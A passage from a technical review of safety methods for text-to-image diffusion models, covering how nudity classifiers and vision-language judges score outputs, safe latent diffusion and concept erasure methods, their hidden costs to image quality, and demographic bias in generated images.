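| Xiang and colleagues | 0.45 | 94% | 36% |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.7 | 30% | 51% |
| Kil and colleagues | 0.8 | 65% | 33% |

The rows can't be compared because each study used different prompts. (Kil and colleagues used four sets, and the table shows the one with 142 prompts.) Within a row, different judges assessed the same images. NudeNet gives the higher figure in two studies and the lower one in the third, so we can't conclude that it generally exaggerates. In Kim and colleagues' study, the other judge was ImageGuard, which assesses the whole image and may well have counted sexual pictures in which none of the four body parts was visible.

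The choice of classifier can also change which erasure method appears to perform better. In the study by Kim and colleagues, NudeNet flags 3.0% of images as nude after one older method and 4.7% after another. ImageGuard flags 8.0% for the first method and 6.3% for the second.

### When a stricter check finds nothing

Xiang and colleagues altered the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove nudity and then tested whether anyone could bring it back. NudeNet flagged 19.5% of the cases in one test and 30.5% (36 of 118) in another, but a stricter check found no recognizable nudity in either set. Their published examples of NudeNet's mistakes include blurred patches that look like censorship, men's chests, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets.

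The stricter check puts two yes-or-no questions to LlavaGuard. One asks whether the relevant body parts are recognizable, and the other is about whether the picture as a whole is a nude. For each question $q$, the researchers look at how strongly the model leans towards "yes",

$$m_q=\ell_q(\text{Yes})-\ell_q(\text{No}),$$

where $\ell_q$ is the score that the model gives an answer before it picks one. An image counts as nude only if $m$ is at least 1.0 for the first question and about 1.64 for the second. In addition, either the first margin must reach 2.5 or NudeNet must be at least 70% confident.

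The researchers chose these thresholds using 83 images that they had labelled without knowing which model had produced them. The check correctly identified 15 of the 19 nude images and wrongly flagged none of the other 64, so it is clearly more likely to miss a nude image than to raise a false alarm. These figures probably overstate its accuracy slightly, because the researchers tested it on the same images they had used to choose the thresholds.

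Nearly all of NudeNet's 36 cases must have been false alarms, unless the check does much worse on these images than on the ones used to set it up, which is possible with half-blurred bodies. If the check misses 4 in 19 images that show nudity, and three of the 36 really did, the chance of it missing all three would be about 1%. Xiang and colleagues count strong blur as a success, but someone who wants a usable picture, or who finds a blurred nude offensive, might not.

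Another reason for some caution is that the stricter check favours the researchers' own method. By NudeNet's count, three rival methods did better than theirs in the second test, but by the stricter check none did. Likewise, on all four of Kil and colleagues' prompt sets for nudity, NudeNet flags fewer images from one rival method than from theirs, and their vision-language model reverses the order. They acknowledge that a difference in ranking doesn't show which measure is right. I don't read either case as evidence of bad faith, since NudeNet's errors are real and both groups published the unfavourable numbers. But when researchers introduce a new check along with a new method, the check needs testing by someone else.

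### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models can take context into account when judging images, so they can tell a person in a swimsuit from a nude and a museum display of weapons from a shooting. They can also give more detailed answers than yes or no. Kil and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, to sort images into four classes: safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. The last class is for images that show nothing the rules cover, such as an image from a nudity test with no person in it.

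Twenty volunteers classified 400 images with the same four labels as the model. For the 328 images that received at least three votes, the most common human label matched the model's 62.2% of the time. If "safe" and "partial" count as one class, the figure rises to 82.6%. Agreement on this looser measure was highest for sexual content (93%) and violence (90%) and lowest for hate (79%), shocking content (76%) and harassment (70%).

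The model is less reliable for counting violations than the 82.6% figure suggests, though Kil and colleagues describe it as a useful proxy for human judgment. People found full violations in 34 of the 328 images, while the model flagged 85. It caught 32 of the 34, but the other 53 it flagged were mistakes by the human standard. A study that relied on the model would have reported a violation rate of 26% instead of the 10% that people found.

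A second test used 672 pairs of images from MJ-Bench, a benchmark for such judges, each with one safer image. When Qwen3-VL-8B chose one, it was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 42% when ties count as errors, so it must have called a tie in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4o, a much larger model, was never wrong when it made a choice, but it called even more ties. These models seem good at telling a clearly harmful picture from a clearly harmless one, but they often call a tie where the benchmark's makers rated one image safer.

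The "not relevant" class stops ruined images from counting as safe, but it makes the safety rate harder to interpret. Kil and colleagues define this rate as the share of images classed as "safe" or "partial", so an image that isn't relevant counts against a method even if it is harmless. In one of their results for self-harm prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, the safety rate is only 47%, but 48% of the images were not relevant and just 5% were full violations. The 5% is the more useful figure for judging whether users will see self-harm, since the 47% measures how often the generator avoids a clear violation and still produces a picture on the subject. Reporting the three shares separately, as the researchers do in their appendix, would be clearer.

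### Correcting a score for known errors

A study can partly correct for a classifier's mistakes if it knows how often they occur. Let $\pi$ be the true share of inappropriate images, $f$ the share of harmless images that the classifier flags, and $m$ the share of inappropriate images that it misses. The share it flags is then

$$p=\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{p-f}{1-m-f}.$$

The classifiers flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the I2P prompts. If they flag 9% of harmless images, in line with the error rate that Schramowski and colleagues estimate, and miss no inappropriate ones, the true rate of inappropriate images is $(0.39-0.09)/0.91$, or about 33%. Under the same assumptions, a safer version of the model with 13% of its images flagged would have a true rate of $(0.13-0.09)/0.91$, or about 4%. That is a reduction of 87%, compared with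 two thirds if the scores are left uncorrected.

These estimates depend on how often the classifiers miss inappropriate images and how often they flag harmless ones. If they also missed 20% of inappropriate images, the true rates would be about 42% for the original model, which is higher than its raw score, and 6% for the safer one. The low score is much more sensitive to false alarms. If the classifiers flagged only 5% of the safer model's harmless images, its true rate would be about 8%, double the first estimate, and if they flagged 13%, it would be zero.

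A safety measure may change a classifier's false alarm rate. Xiang and colleagues found that their altered model sometimes produced blurred, skin-coloured patches, which were among the images that NudeNet mistook for nudity. A safety measure can also reduce false alarms, by making the model produce noise that no classifier flags. Researchers can account for this by having people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged images from each model, then estimating the classifier's errors for each model separately. The labelling is tedious, but a few hundred images per model would be enough to catch errors as large as those described here.

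### Whose harmless pictures get blocked

A filter could have an acceptable false alarm rate overall and still block harmless pictures of some groups far more often than others. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. The clearest measurement is the comparison of Trump with four other subjects, which covers only one man, one prompt and 15 pictures. Rando and colleagues present it as an example of how unexpected associations in CLIP can make a filter unfair. The same mechanism could affect whole groups. Captions in LAION-400M linked words such as "Latina" and "Desi" to pornography, and CLIP may have learned similar links from its own training data, though nobody has shown that it did. The analysis of queer identity terms by Díaz and colleagues also doesn't show how often a filter for sexual content removes harmless pictures.

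Some of the inequality comes from how nudity is defined. Kim and colleagues count exposed female breasts but not male ones, and Xiang and colleagues explicitly exclude the male chest. A filter with these rules would block an image of a woman breastfeeding but allow one of a man without a shirt. Many platforms have the same policy, so a developer may not consider this an error. It would still disproportionately affect women and cultures in which women's bare breasts aren't considered sexual.

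It wouldn't be hard to test whether a filter wrongly blocks pictures of some groups more often than others. Researchers could generate harmless pictures that differ only in who is shown, with the same clothes, pose and setting, have people confirm that they are harmless, and compare how often the filter blocks each group. They would need roughly 630 pictures per group to reliably tell a false alarm rate of 9% from one of 14%. The result would matter to users and also to researchers measuring bias in generators, because a classifier that wrongly detects nudity more often in pictures of one group will make generators appear to sexualize that group.

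## Tests of methods that change how the model generates

Safe generation methods steer the denoising process or alter the model's weights, so a user with a risky prompt still gets an image. Researchers have to measure how much inappropriate content remains and how much the method degrades images that would have been harmless without it, though they have usually measured this degradation rather crudely.

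### How safe latent diffusion steers a picture

Safe latent diffusion adds a third noise prediction, based on a written list of unwanted concepts, to the two used in classifier-free guidance. Schramowski and colleagues used a list of 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood", "drug use" and "cruelty". According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, users of the released program can read and change the list.

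The method works separately on each of the 16,384 numbers in the compressed picture. For one of these numbers, let $e_0$ be the network's prediction without a prompt, $e_p$ its prediction with the prompt, and $e_S$ its prediction for the list. Ordinary guidance with scale $s$ gives $e_0+s(e_p-e_0)$. The difference $e_p-e_0$ leads towards the prompt, and $e_S-e_0$ leads towards the unwanted concepts in the same way. Safe latent diffusion subtracts part of the second difference from the first:

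$$\bar e=e_0+s\,(e_p-e_0-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,(e_S-e_0).$$

The factor $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much to subtract:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|e_p-e_S|\big) & \text{if } e_p-e_S<\lambda,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a threshold and $s_S$ is the safety scale, usually in the hundreds or thousands. If the prompt's prediction is higher than the list's by $\lambda$ or more, the program leaves the number alone. Otherwise it makes a correction, which reaches full strength once the two predictions differ by $1/s_S$. (When they are exactly equal, the correction is zero, which seems odd. But at a safety scale of 1000, a difference of 0.001 is already enough for the full correction.)

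Schramowski and colleagues' paper has "max" where this formula has "min", in both the preprint and the conference version. With "max", the factor could never fall below 1 and could rise far above it. But they write that the factor is capped at 1 to avoid damaging the image. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version of the Hugging Face program for another software framework, also caps the factor at 1. It does this with the setting "max=1.0", which may be how "max" got into the formula by mistake.

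Suppose that for one number the network predicts 0.150 without a prompt, 0.200 with it, and 0.1995 for the list. At a guidance scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives $0.150+7.5\times0.050=0.525$. With a threshold of 0.01 and a safety scale of 1000, safe latent diffusion proceeds as follows:

1. The prompt's prediction minus the list's is 0.0005. This is below the threshold, so the program makes a correction.
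2. The factor is $1000\times0.0005=0.5$.
3. The correction is $0.5\times(0.1995-0.150)=0.02475$.
4. The result is $0.150+7.5\times(0.050-0.02475)\approx0.339$.

The prompt still affects this number, but only about half as strongly. With the formula as printed, the factor would be 1 and the result about 0.154, so the prompt would have almost no effect.

Two refinements control the timing. The first denoising steps settle the layout of a picture, and a strong correction at that stage can turn it into a different picture. The program therefore waits for a number of warm-up steps before it applies any correction. It also keeps a running average $\nu$ of past corrections, called momentum, and adds a share of it to the current one:

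$$\gamma_t=\mu\,(e_S-e_0)+s_m\,\nu_t,\qquad \nu_{t+1}=\beta\,\nu_t+(1-\beta)\,\gamma_t.$$

The average starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up, so the program can make larger changes afterwards if unwanted content already fills much of the picture. If the correction to a number would otherwise be the same at every step, momentum enlarges that correction by a factor of up to $1/(1-s_m)$. With $s_m=0.3$, the correction in the example would grow from 0.025 to about 0.035, lowering the result further, to about 0.26.

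### Results on the I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings and tested each on the I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of image quality for which lower is better.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum share $s_m$ | I2P images flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
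| No steering | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. The medium setting tends to cover nudity with something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings with something more like a dress. At the maximum setting, the classifiers still flagged 14% of the images for violence and 13% for shocking content, compared with 6% for sexual content. Schramowski and colleagues believe most of these flags are false alarms.

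The steering works much less well on some prompts than on others. At the strong setting, someone who tries 25 I2P prompts should still expect 72% of the images from the worst prompt to be inappropriate, down from 96% without steering.

A simpler alternative is a negative prompt, which describes what the user doesn't want to see. The program uses it in place of the empty prompt, so guidance becomes $e_S+s(e_p-e_S)$. When Schramowski and colleagues entered their list as a negative prompt, the classifiers flagged 18% of the images. This was worse than safe latent diffusion at the strong and maximum settings, but slightly better than at the medium setting and much better than at the weak one. Their claim that the negative prompt works worse therefore holds only for the two strongest settings.

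They also observe that the maximum setting often behaves like a negative prompt. This is because, with $\mu=1$ everywhere and no momentum, safe latent diffusion gives $e_0+s(e_p-e_S)$, which differs from the negative prompt only in its first term. Safe latent diffusion is more complicated, but it lets developers choose how strongly and how early to intervene. A negative prompt applies in full from the first step and usually produces a quite different picture. Using the negative prompt for safety also takes away a tool that many users want for other purposes.

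### Two standard scores and a user study

FID compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. An image recognition network turns every picture into a vector. For each set, the program computes the average vector $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$, which records how the components vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

$$\text{FID}=\lVert m_r-m_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

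FID is 0 if both sets have the same averages and covariances. It doesn't depend on which prompt produced which picture, so a generator that swapped cats and dogs could still score well.

CLIPScore measures how well each picture fits its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt, often multiplied by 100. Schramowski and colleagues report it as a distance, which rose from 0.75 without steering to 0.76 at the two strongest settings.

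Because such scores don't always match what people prefer, Schramowski and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare images made with and without steering. They used 200 prompts from DrawBench, a general test for image generators. Across the four settings, workers rated the steered image as equal or better in quality in 62% to 64% of their answers, and as equal or better in matching the prompt in 59% to 61%. The researchers conclude that users slightly prefer the steered images.

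These percentages alone don't show a preference, because they include ties. For example, a total of 63% could consist of 30% ties and 33% favouring the steered image, with the other 37% favouring the original. The researchers' more detailed results are better evidence. As the steering became stronger, answers about quality moved from ties towards the steered image, which the researchers attribute to more cheerful content, such as happy pets. The steering evidently did not make pictures uglier, but it is harder to judge from these answers whether it removed details that the prompt asked for.

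### Attempts to steer more precisely

A single list treats all unwanted content alike. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of harm and shows that these directions conflict for many prompts and at many denoising steps. A correction away from violence may therefore do little to reduce sexual content, or may work against the correction for it.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) addresses another weakness of safe latent diffusion, which uses the same list to determine both what to avoid and how strongly to correct each step. The paper adds a control program that compares the planned correction with the direction of the prompt. The program then applies a strong correction, a milder one, or none of its own, leaving safe latent diffusion to act alone. On prompts from CoPro, a benchmark with the same seven categories as I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced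 inappropriate images 22% of the time. Safe latent diffusion reduced this to 17%, and adding the control program reduced it to 13%. CLIPScore fell from 29.8 to 29.7 with safe latent diffusion and to 29.0 with the control program added.

The drop from 22% to 17% is much smaller than the reductions on I2P at every setting except the weak one. The base rate was also lower than on I2P, so false alarms may make up more of the remaining 17%. Either way, developers shouldn't expect the I2P results to carry over to other prompts.

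### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes the model itself, so users can't simply switch it off as they can with steering. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues introduced a widely used method, Erased Stable Diffusion, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). The method trains the network to respond to a concept's name as if the name were a negative prompt.

The developer supplies the name of the concept, such as "nudity", but no pictures. Training then repeats these steps:

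1. The program starts with two copies of the network. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$, and the other, with weights $\theta$, is free to change.
2. The changing copy begins to generate a picture of the concept $c$ and stops at a random denoising step, which gives a noisy grid $z_t$.
3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this grid twice, with and without the concept's name.
4. The program computes a target that points away from the concept and adjusts the changing copy to bring its own prediction for the concept closer to the target.

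The training objective is to make the following quantity small:

$$L(\theta)=\Big\lVert\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\big]\Big)\Big\rVert^2.$$

The term in square brackets is the direction in which the concept's name shifts the original model's prediction, and $\eta$ sets how far the target lies in the opposite direction. Suppose the original model predicts 0.150 without a prompt and 0.1995 for "nudity". With $\eta=1$, the target is $0.150-0.0495=0.1005$. After the new model learns this target, ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives $0.150+7.5\times(-0.0495)\approx-0.22$, where the original model would have given 0.52. The usual guidance formula now steers away from nudity without an extra program.

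The developer also has to choose which weights to change. Cross-attention layers bring the words of the prompt into the network, and changing only these layers mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits removing an artist's style. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues change the other layers instead, so that the concept also becomes rarer when the prompt doesn't mention it. This matters a lot for I2P because many of its prompts lead to nudity without naming it.

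*Decoupled Safety Control* reports that Erased Stable Diffusion lowered the CLIPScore for harmless captions from 31.4 to 30.6 and raised FID from 25.0 to 27.4. The method can also remove more than the developer intended, because the target directs the model away from the concept without specifying what to draw instead. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the method to erase the names of celebrities. Every prompt asked for a person, but their software detected a face in only 66% to 74% of the resulting pictures.

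### Retraining the text encoder

If the text encoder produces nearly the same vectors for an explicit prompt and a harmless one, the pictures should be nearly the same too. Several recent methods therefore retrain only the encoder.

For their own method, TEA, Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless versions of each. For example, they paired a prompt for a topless woman in a garden with one for a woman in a summer dress in the same place. They then trained two networks against each other. A small classifier learned to tell from a word's vector whether it came from an explicit or a harmless prompt, and the text encoder learned to make this impossible. The encoder's objective has two parts,

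$$L=\lambda_{\text{adv}}\cdot\operatorname{mean}\big[-\log(1-D(h))\big]+\lambda_{\text{pres}}\cdot\operatorname{mean}\big[1-\cos(h',h'_{\text{old}})\big].$$

In the first part, $h$ is the vector of a word in an explicit prompt, and $D(h)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to "explicit". This part becomes small when the classifier mistakes explicit prompts for harmless ones. The second part keeps the new vector $h'$ of each word in a harmless prompt close to $h'_{\text{old}}$, the word's vector from the original encoder. The weights $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{pres}}$ balance removing nudity against preserving everything else.

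The researchers trained the text encoder on every word of a prompt, not only on explicit words like "topless", because the encoder mixes information between words. If "woman" and "garden" come after "topless" in a prompt, their vectors also carry some of its meaning. When the researchers retrained the encoder on the explicit words alone, nudity was harder to suppress.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect the method to work. Let $R_{\text{explicit}}$ and $R_{\text{harmless}}$ be the shares of nude pictures from the two kinds of prompt. Then

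$$R_{\text{explicit}}\le R_{\text{harmless}}+\tfrac12\,d,$$

where $d$ is 0 if no classifier can tell the two sets of vectors apart and 2 if some classifier can do so perfectly. If the best classifier called 55% of the explicit prompts explicit and 45% of the harmless ones, $d$ would be 0.2, and explicit prompts could lead to nudity at most ten percentage points more often than harmless ones. In practice, training made the two sets harder to tell apart but not identical, and the inequality says nothing about explicit prompts that differ from those in the comparison. The evidence for the method has to come from tests.

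Farashah and colleagues generated one image from each of the 4,703 I2P prompts with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 modified with their method. NudeNet detected eight exposed body parts in these images, over 99% fewer than in the original model's images. Detections of male body parts fell about as much as those of female ones, although most of the training prompts described women. The method reduces nudity much more than safe latent diffusion does, but it does nothing about the violence, self-harm or hate in the other I2P categories unless someone trains it on those too.

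Retraining took about five seconds on a single graphics processor. Farashah and colleagues give training times of about 90 seconds for DES, another text encoder method; about 40 minutes for Erased Stable Diffusion; and 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, which trains the encoder against hostile prompts. None of the four slows the generator down afterwards. Safe latent diffusion needs no training, but each picture takes about one and a half times as long, as expected from three predictions per step instead of two.

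Erasing several concepts harms a model's pictures of other concepts more than erasing one does. After the researchers erased one celebrity's name, recognition software still identified 89.7% of the pictures of 100 other celebrities, almost the same as for the original model. After they erased ten names, it identified 82.6%. The broad categories of I2P cover far more than ten concepts, so erasing all of them this way could make the model considerably worse at generating related ones.

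No erasure method so far is a permanent guarantee, since erased concepts can return under hostile prompts or further training.

### What the usual scores miss

Most papers on safe generation report FID and CLIPScore for harmless captions and conclude from small changes in these scores that the generator works as well as before. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this conclusion with TIFA, a benchmark of about 4,000 prompts and over 25,000 questions about the resulting pictures. For a prompt about three red vases, the questions might be how many vases there are and what colour they are. A vision-language model answers from the picture, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

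The table shows some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second column gives the share of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts in which NudeNet detected nudity. RECE and MACE are concept erasure methods that edit the weights through which the prompt affects the image, and SAGE is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Nudity on I2P's sexual prompts | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
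| Original model | 34.3% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| Safe latent diffusion | 20.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| RECE | 6.0% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| DES | 1.2% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES lowers the TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6, a loss of 6.2%, although it has almost no side effects by the usual scores, since FID improves and CLIPScore drops by only one point. On questions about food, TIFA falls by 13.0 percentage points, from 84.1 to 71.1, compared with only about one point on questions about spatial relations. Users who never ask for sexual content could therefore easily notice that the generator has become worse at drawing food.

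Yousaf and colleagues fault both standard scores, FID and CLIPScore, but in their own results CLIPScore does better than FID. It ranks the nine modified models in their full comparison in the same order as TIFA, except that it ties DES with safe latent diffusion. CLIPScore therefore does reflect the damage on average, but its values lie in such a narrow range that researchers dismiss a drop of one point as negligible. It also doesn't show which subjects are affected, and it can be wrong about individual pictures. In one of Yousaf and colleagues' examples, a picture with the wrong vases scores higher than one with the right ones.

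FID values are also hard to compare between papers, because they depend on the number of pictures and the details of the test. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 14.43 in Schramowski and colleagues' test, 17.23 in Yousaf and colleagues', and 25.04 in *Decoupled Safety Control*. Results can differ even more when researchers rerun older methods. Safe-CLIP, another method that retrains the text encoder, lowers CLIPScore by 16% in Yousaf and colleagues' comparison but by only 1% in Farashah and colleagues'. The two groups must have run it differently, and a reader can't tell which result represents the method more fairly.

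### Why prompt following suffers, and a remedy

To find the cause, Yousaf and colleagues examined the vectors that the text encoder produces for harmless prompts. They measured the spread of these vectors as their average squared distance from the mean,

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of prompt $i$, $\bar z$ is the mean and $B$ is the number of prompts. With DES, the spread was 80% of the original, and with AdvUnlearn, which does worse on TIFA, it was 72%. For food prompts under DES it was 68%. When vectors crowd together, the image network presumably has more trouble telling similar prompts apart.

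The researchers also compared each prompt's five nearest prompts before and after the safety training. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of prompts in both groups by the number in at least one. If three of the five stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Under DES, categories with less overlap lost more on TIFA, with a correlation of −0.90. The correlation for the spread was similar, at −0.86. Each correlation is based on only about a dozen categories, so on their own they are weak evidence of a cause.

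SAGE provides a stronger test because it changes the vectors deliberately. It adds two penalties to the training objective of DES, one that applies whenever the spread falls below that of the original encoder and one that preserves the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. Preserving the old pattern exactly might bring nudity back, since even harmless prompts can have some association with it. SAGE therefore shifts the new vectors towards "nudity" before comparing the similarities.

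SAGE recovers most of the loss, with a TIFA score of 75.4, and produces no more nudity than DES on I2P's sexual prompts. The spread penalty alone raises TIFA to 74.5. The neighbour penalty alone raises it to 76.0, almost the original level, but makes the model somewhat easier to defeat. These results support the explanation for methods that retrain the text encoder. The explanation can't fully account for the loss in concept erasure, because MACE doesn't change the text encoder and still loses 18% on TIFA.

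The finding also raises doubts about TEA. When they removed nudity, Farashah and colleagues judged harmless pictures only by FID and CLIPScore, and CLIPScore fell from 31.5 to 30.7. The second part of TEA's objective preserves each vector separately, as DES does, but not the distances between them. It also covers only the harmless prompts in the training pairs, which are mostly about clothed women. The training does not protect prompts about food or vases, so TEA could well have losses of the kind that Yousaf and colleagues found. A TIFA test would show whether it does.

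### Old test models and newer generators

Nearly all these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which appeared in 2022. Yousaf and colleagues, Farashah and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* all used it for their main tests in 2026. Researchers still use it because it is small and public, and because they can compare a new method with dozens of older ones under the same conditions. But few people would choose it to generate images today, and newer generators have a different structure. *SafeRoPE* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX process words and image pieces together in one transformer, and credits these models with large gains in prompt following and image quality.

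Many older methods don't work with the new structure. When Farashah and colleagues moved to Stable Diffusion 3.5, they could not apply most of the training-based methods from their comparison. Safe latent diffusion depends on ordinary guidance, and MindSpore Lab's program turns the method off if the guidance scale is 1 or less. Some fast generators, such as SDXL-Turbo, normally run without guidance, so the method would have no effect on them.

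The methods that do transfer can perform very differently. Farashah and colleagues tested three of them on both models with prompts designed to produce nudity. One of the three, SAFREE, needs no training and removes unwanted concepts from the prompt's vectors during generation. The figures are averages over three sets of prompts.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
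| Original model | 93% | 43% |
| SAFREE | 56% | 25% |
| DES | 1% | 25% |
| TEA | 1% | 7% |

On the older model, DES works as well as TEA and far better than SAFREE, but on the newer one it works no better than SAFREE. Results on the older model may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a method for a current generator. TEA keeps most of its effect on the newer model, though this result comes from a paper that introduces TEA, and the prompts are harder than most users write.

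FLUX uses two of the same text encoders as Stable Diffusion 3.5, so Farashah and colleagues put the retrained encoders into FLUX without further training. The share of images that NudeNet flagged fell from 66% to 25%. Many of the remaining flags were for clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LlavaGuard found nudity or sexual content in less than 1% of the images on two of the three prompt sets, but in 16% on the third. The researchers report no quality scores for FLUX.

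*Decoupled Safety Control* includes one test on Stable Diffusion 3. SAFREE alone let through nudity for 22 of 79 prompts, and adding the control program reduced this to 3. CLIPScore fell slightly, from 31.2 to 30.8. The exact rates are uncertain with so few prompts, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

Side effects on newer generators are less well known than the safety results, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be a poor model for studying them. Yousaf and colleagues also used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and numbers. The original model gets only 37% of the counting prompts right. The researchers left out prompts about the position of objects and about which object has which colour, because the model nearly always fails on them. Newer generators follow detailed prompts much better, so a safety method could damage abilities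 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 lacks. TEA's CLIPScore fell by 1.1 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.7 on the older model.

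## Studies that trace bias in outputs to the training data

Researchers have found skews in training data through audits and in generated images through prompt tests. To find out whether the skews in the images come from the data, they have to measure the same thing in both and compare. Few have done so, because it requires an open model and public training data.

### Nudity by country

Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "[country] body" (for example, "Japanese body") for 50 countries. They chose the phrase because it is ambiguous, since a web image search for it might return comparisons of average body types, or flags. They generated 100 images per country with the same settings and used NudeNet to count those with exposed genitals. Then they retrieved the 100 images in LAION-2B-en whose CLIP vectors were closest to each phrase and counted the nude images among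 them.

| Images | Nude for Japan | Nude on average for the 50 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training images | 90% | 22% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | over 75% | 35% |
| The same model with safe latent diffusion | 12.0% | 9.25% |

Japan ranked first for nudity in both the training images and the output. Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the top five in the training images, and the generator produced far more nudity for Asian countries than for African or American ones. But it also did so for European countries, and its output contained more nudity on average than the training images. Schramowski and colleagues don't report how well the two rankings agree across all 50 countries.

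The training data is a plausible source of the pattern, but CLIP could also be a source. The comparison used CLIP to select the training images, and Stable Diffusion uses it to turn prompts into vectors. If CLIP had learned from its own training data to associate "Japanese" with nudity, the search would rank nude pictures higher and the generator would also be more likely to produce them. The 100 nearest images are therefore not a fair sample of what the generator learned from.

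Safe latent diffusion removed about three quarters of the nudity, but countries whose images had more nudity before the steering still tended to have more afterwards. The rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data, produced nudity for only 12% of the same prompts on average. This is consistent with the data being the cause, but version 2.0 also has a different text encoder.

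### What generators draw for jobs and for "a person"

Most research on bias looks only at the output. Much of it follows two studies from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues prompted generators with occupations and descriptions of people. Smith and colleagues give the example of the prompt "a person stealing", which didn't mention race but produced pictures of people with dark skin. Stereotypes persisted even when the prompt contradicted them. Luccioni and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, compared generated pictures of professions with US labour statistics. Also in 2023, Naik and Nushi found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the real US workforce.

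Current generators still have strong skews. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six open models on hospital jobs, and all six drew nurses exclusively as women and surgeons mostly as men. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, generated 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations with FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. About 99% of the nurses were women, and between 94% and 100% of the mechanics were men, depending on the model. The researchers also put people in places and activities that had nothing to do with their jobs. The scenery changed, but the share of women among nurses and of men among mechanics moved by less than four points on average. (These are examples that the researchers picked to illustrate stable associations, and many other features varied more.)

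Newer models are not reliably more balanced. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found men in 76.4% of 8,000 images. Even in jobs that women have historically dominated, 57.6% of the images showed men. SDXL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, although the differences were small.

The direction of the skew depends on the model. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared generated images with the US workforce. All the models almost always exaggerated the majority in jobs done mostly by men, but in jobs done mostly by women, FLUX models usually exaggerated the majority while Stable Diffusion models usually reduced it. *Beyond the Prompt* likewise reports that FLUX.1-dev drew women in most hospital roles, while SDXL and Qwen-Image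 mostly drew men. If all these developers trained on similar web data, that data alone can't explain the differences.

Commercial generators differ in the same way. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, 400 times each. More than 96% of the people in both models' images were white, but Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men.

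Counting how many people from each group appear in generated images doesn't reveal every bias. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) scored the attractiveness of 51,300 faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts named a race or nationality but never mentioned looks. On both of the main automated measures, White faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian ones for every generator. The scoring programs may be biased towards White faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. The gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. The generators evidently have a bias beyond any in the scoring programs.

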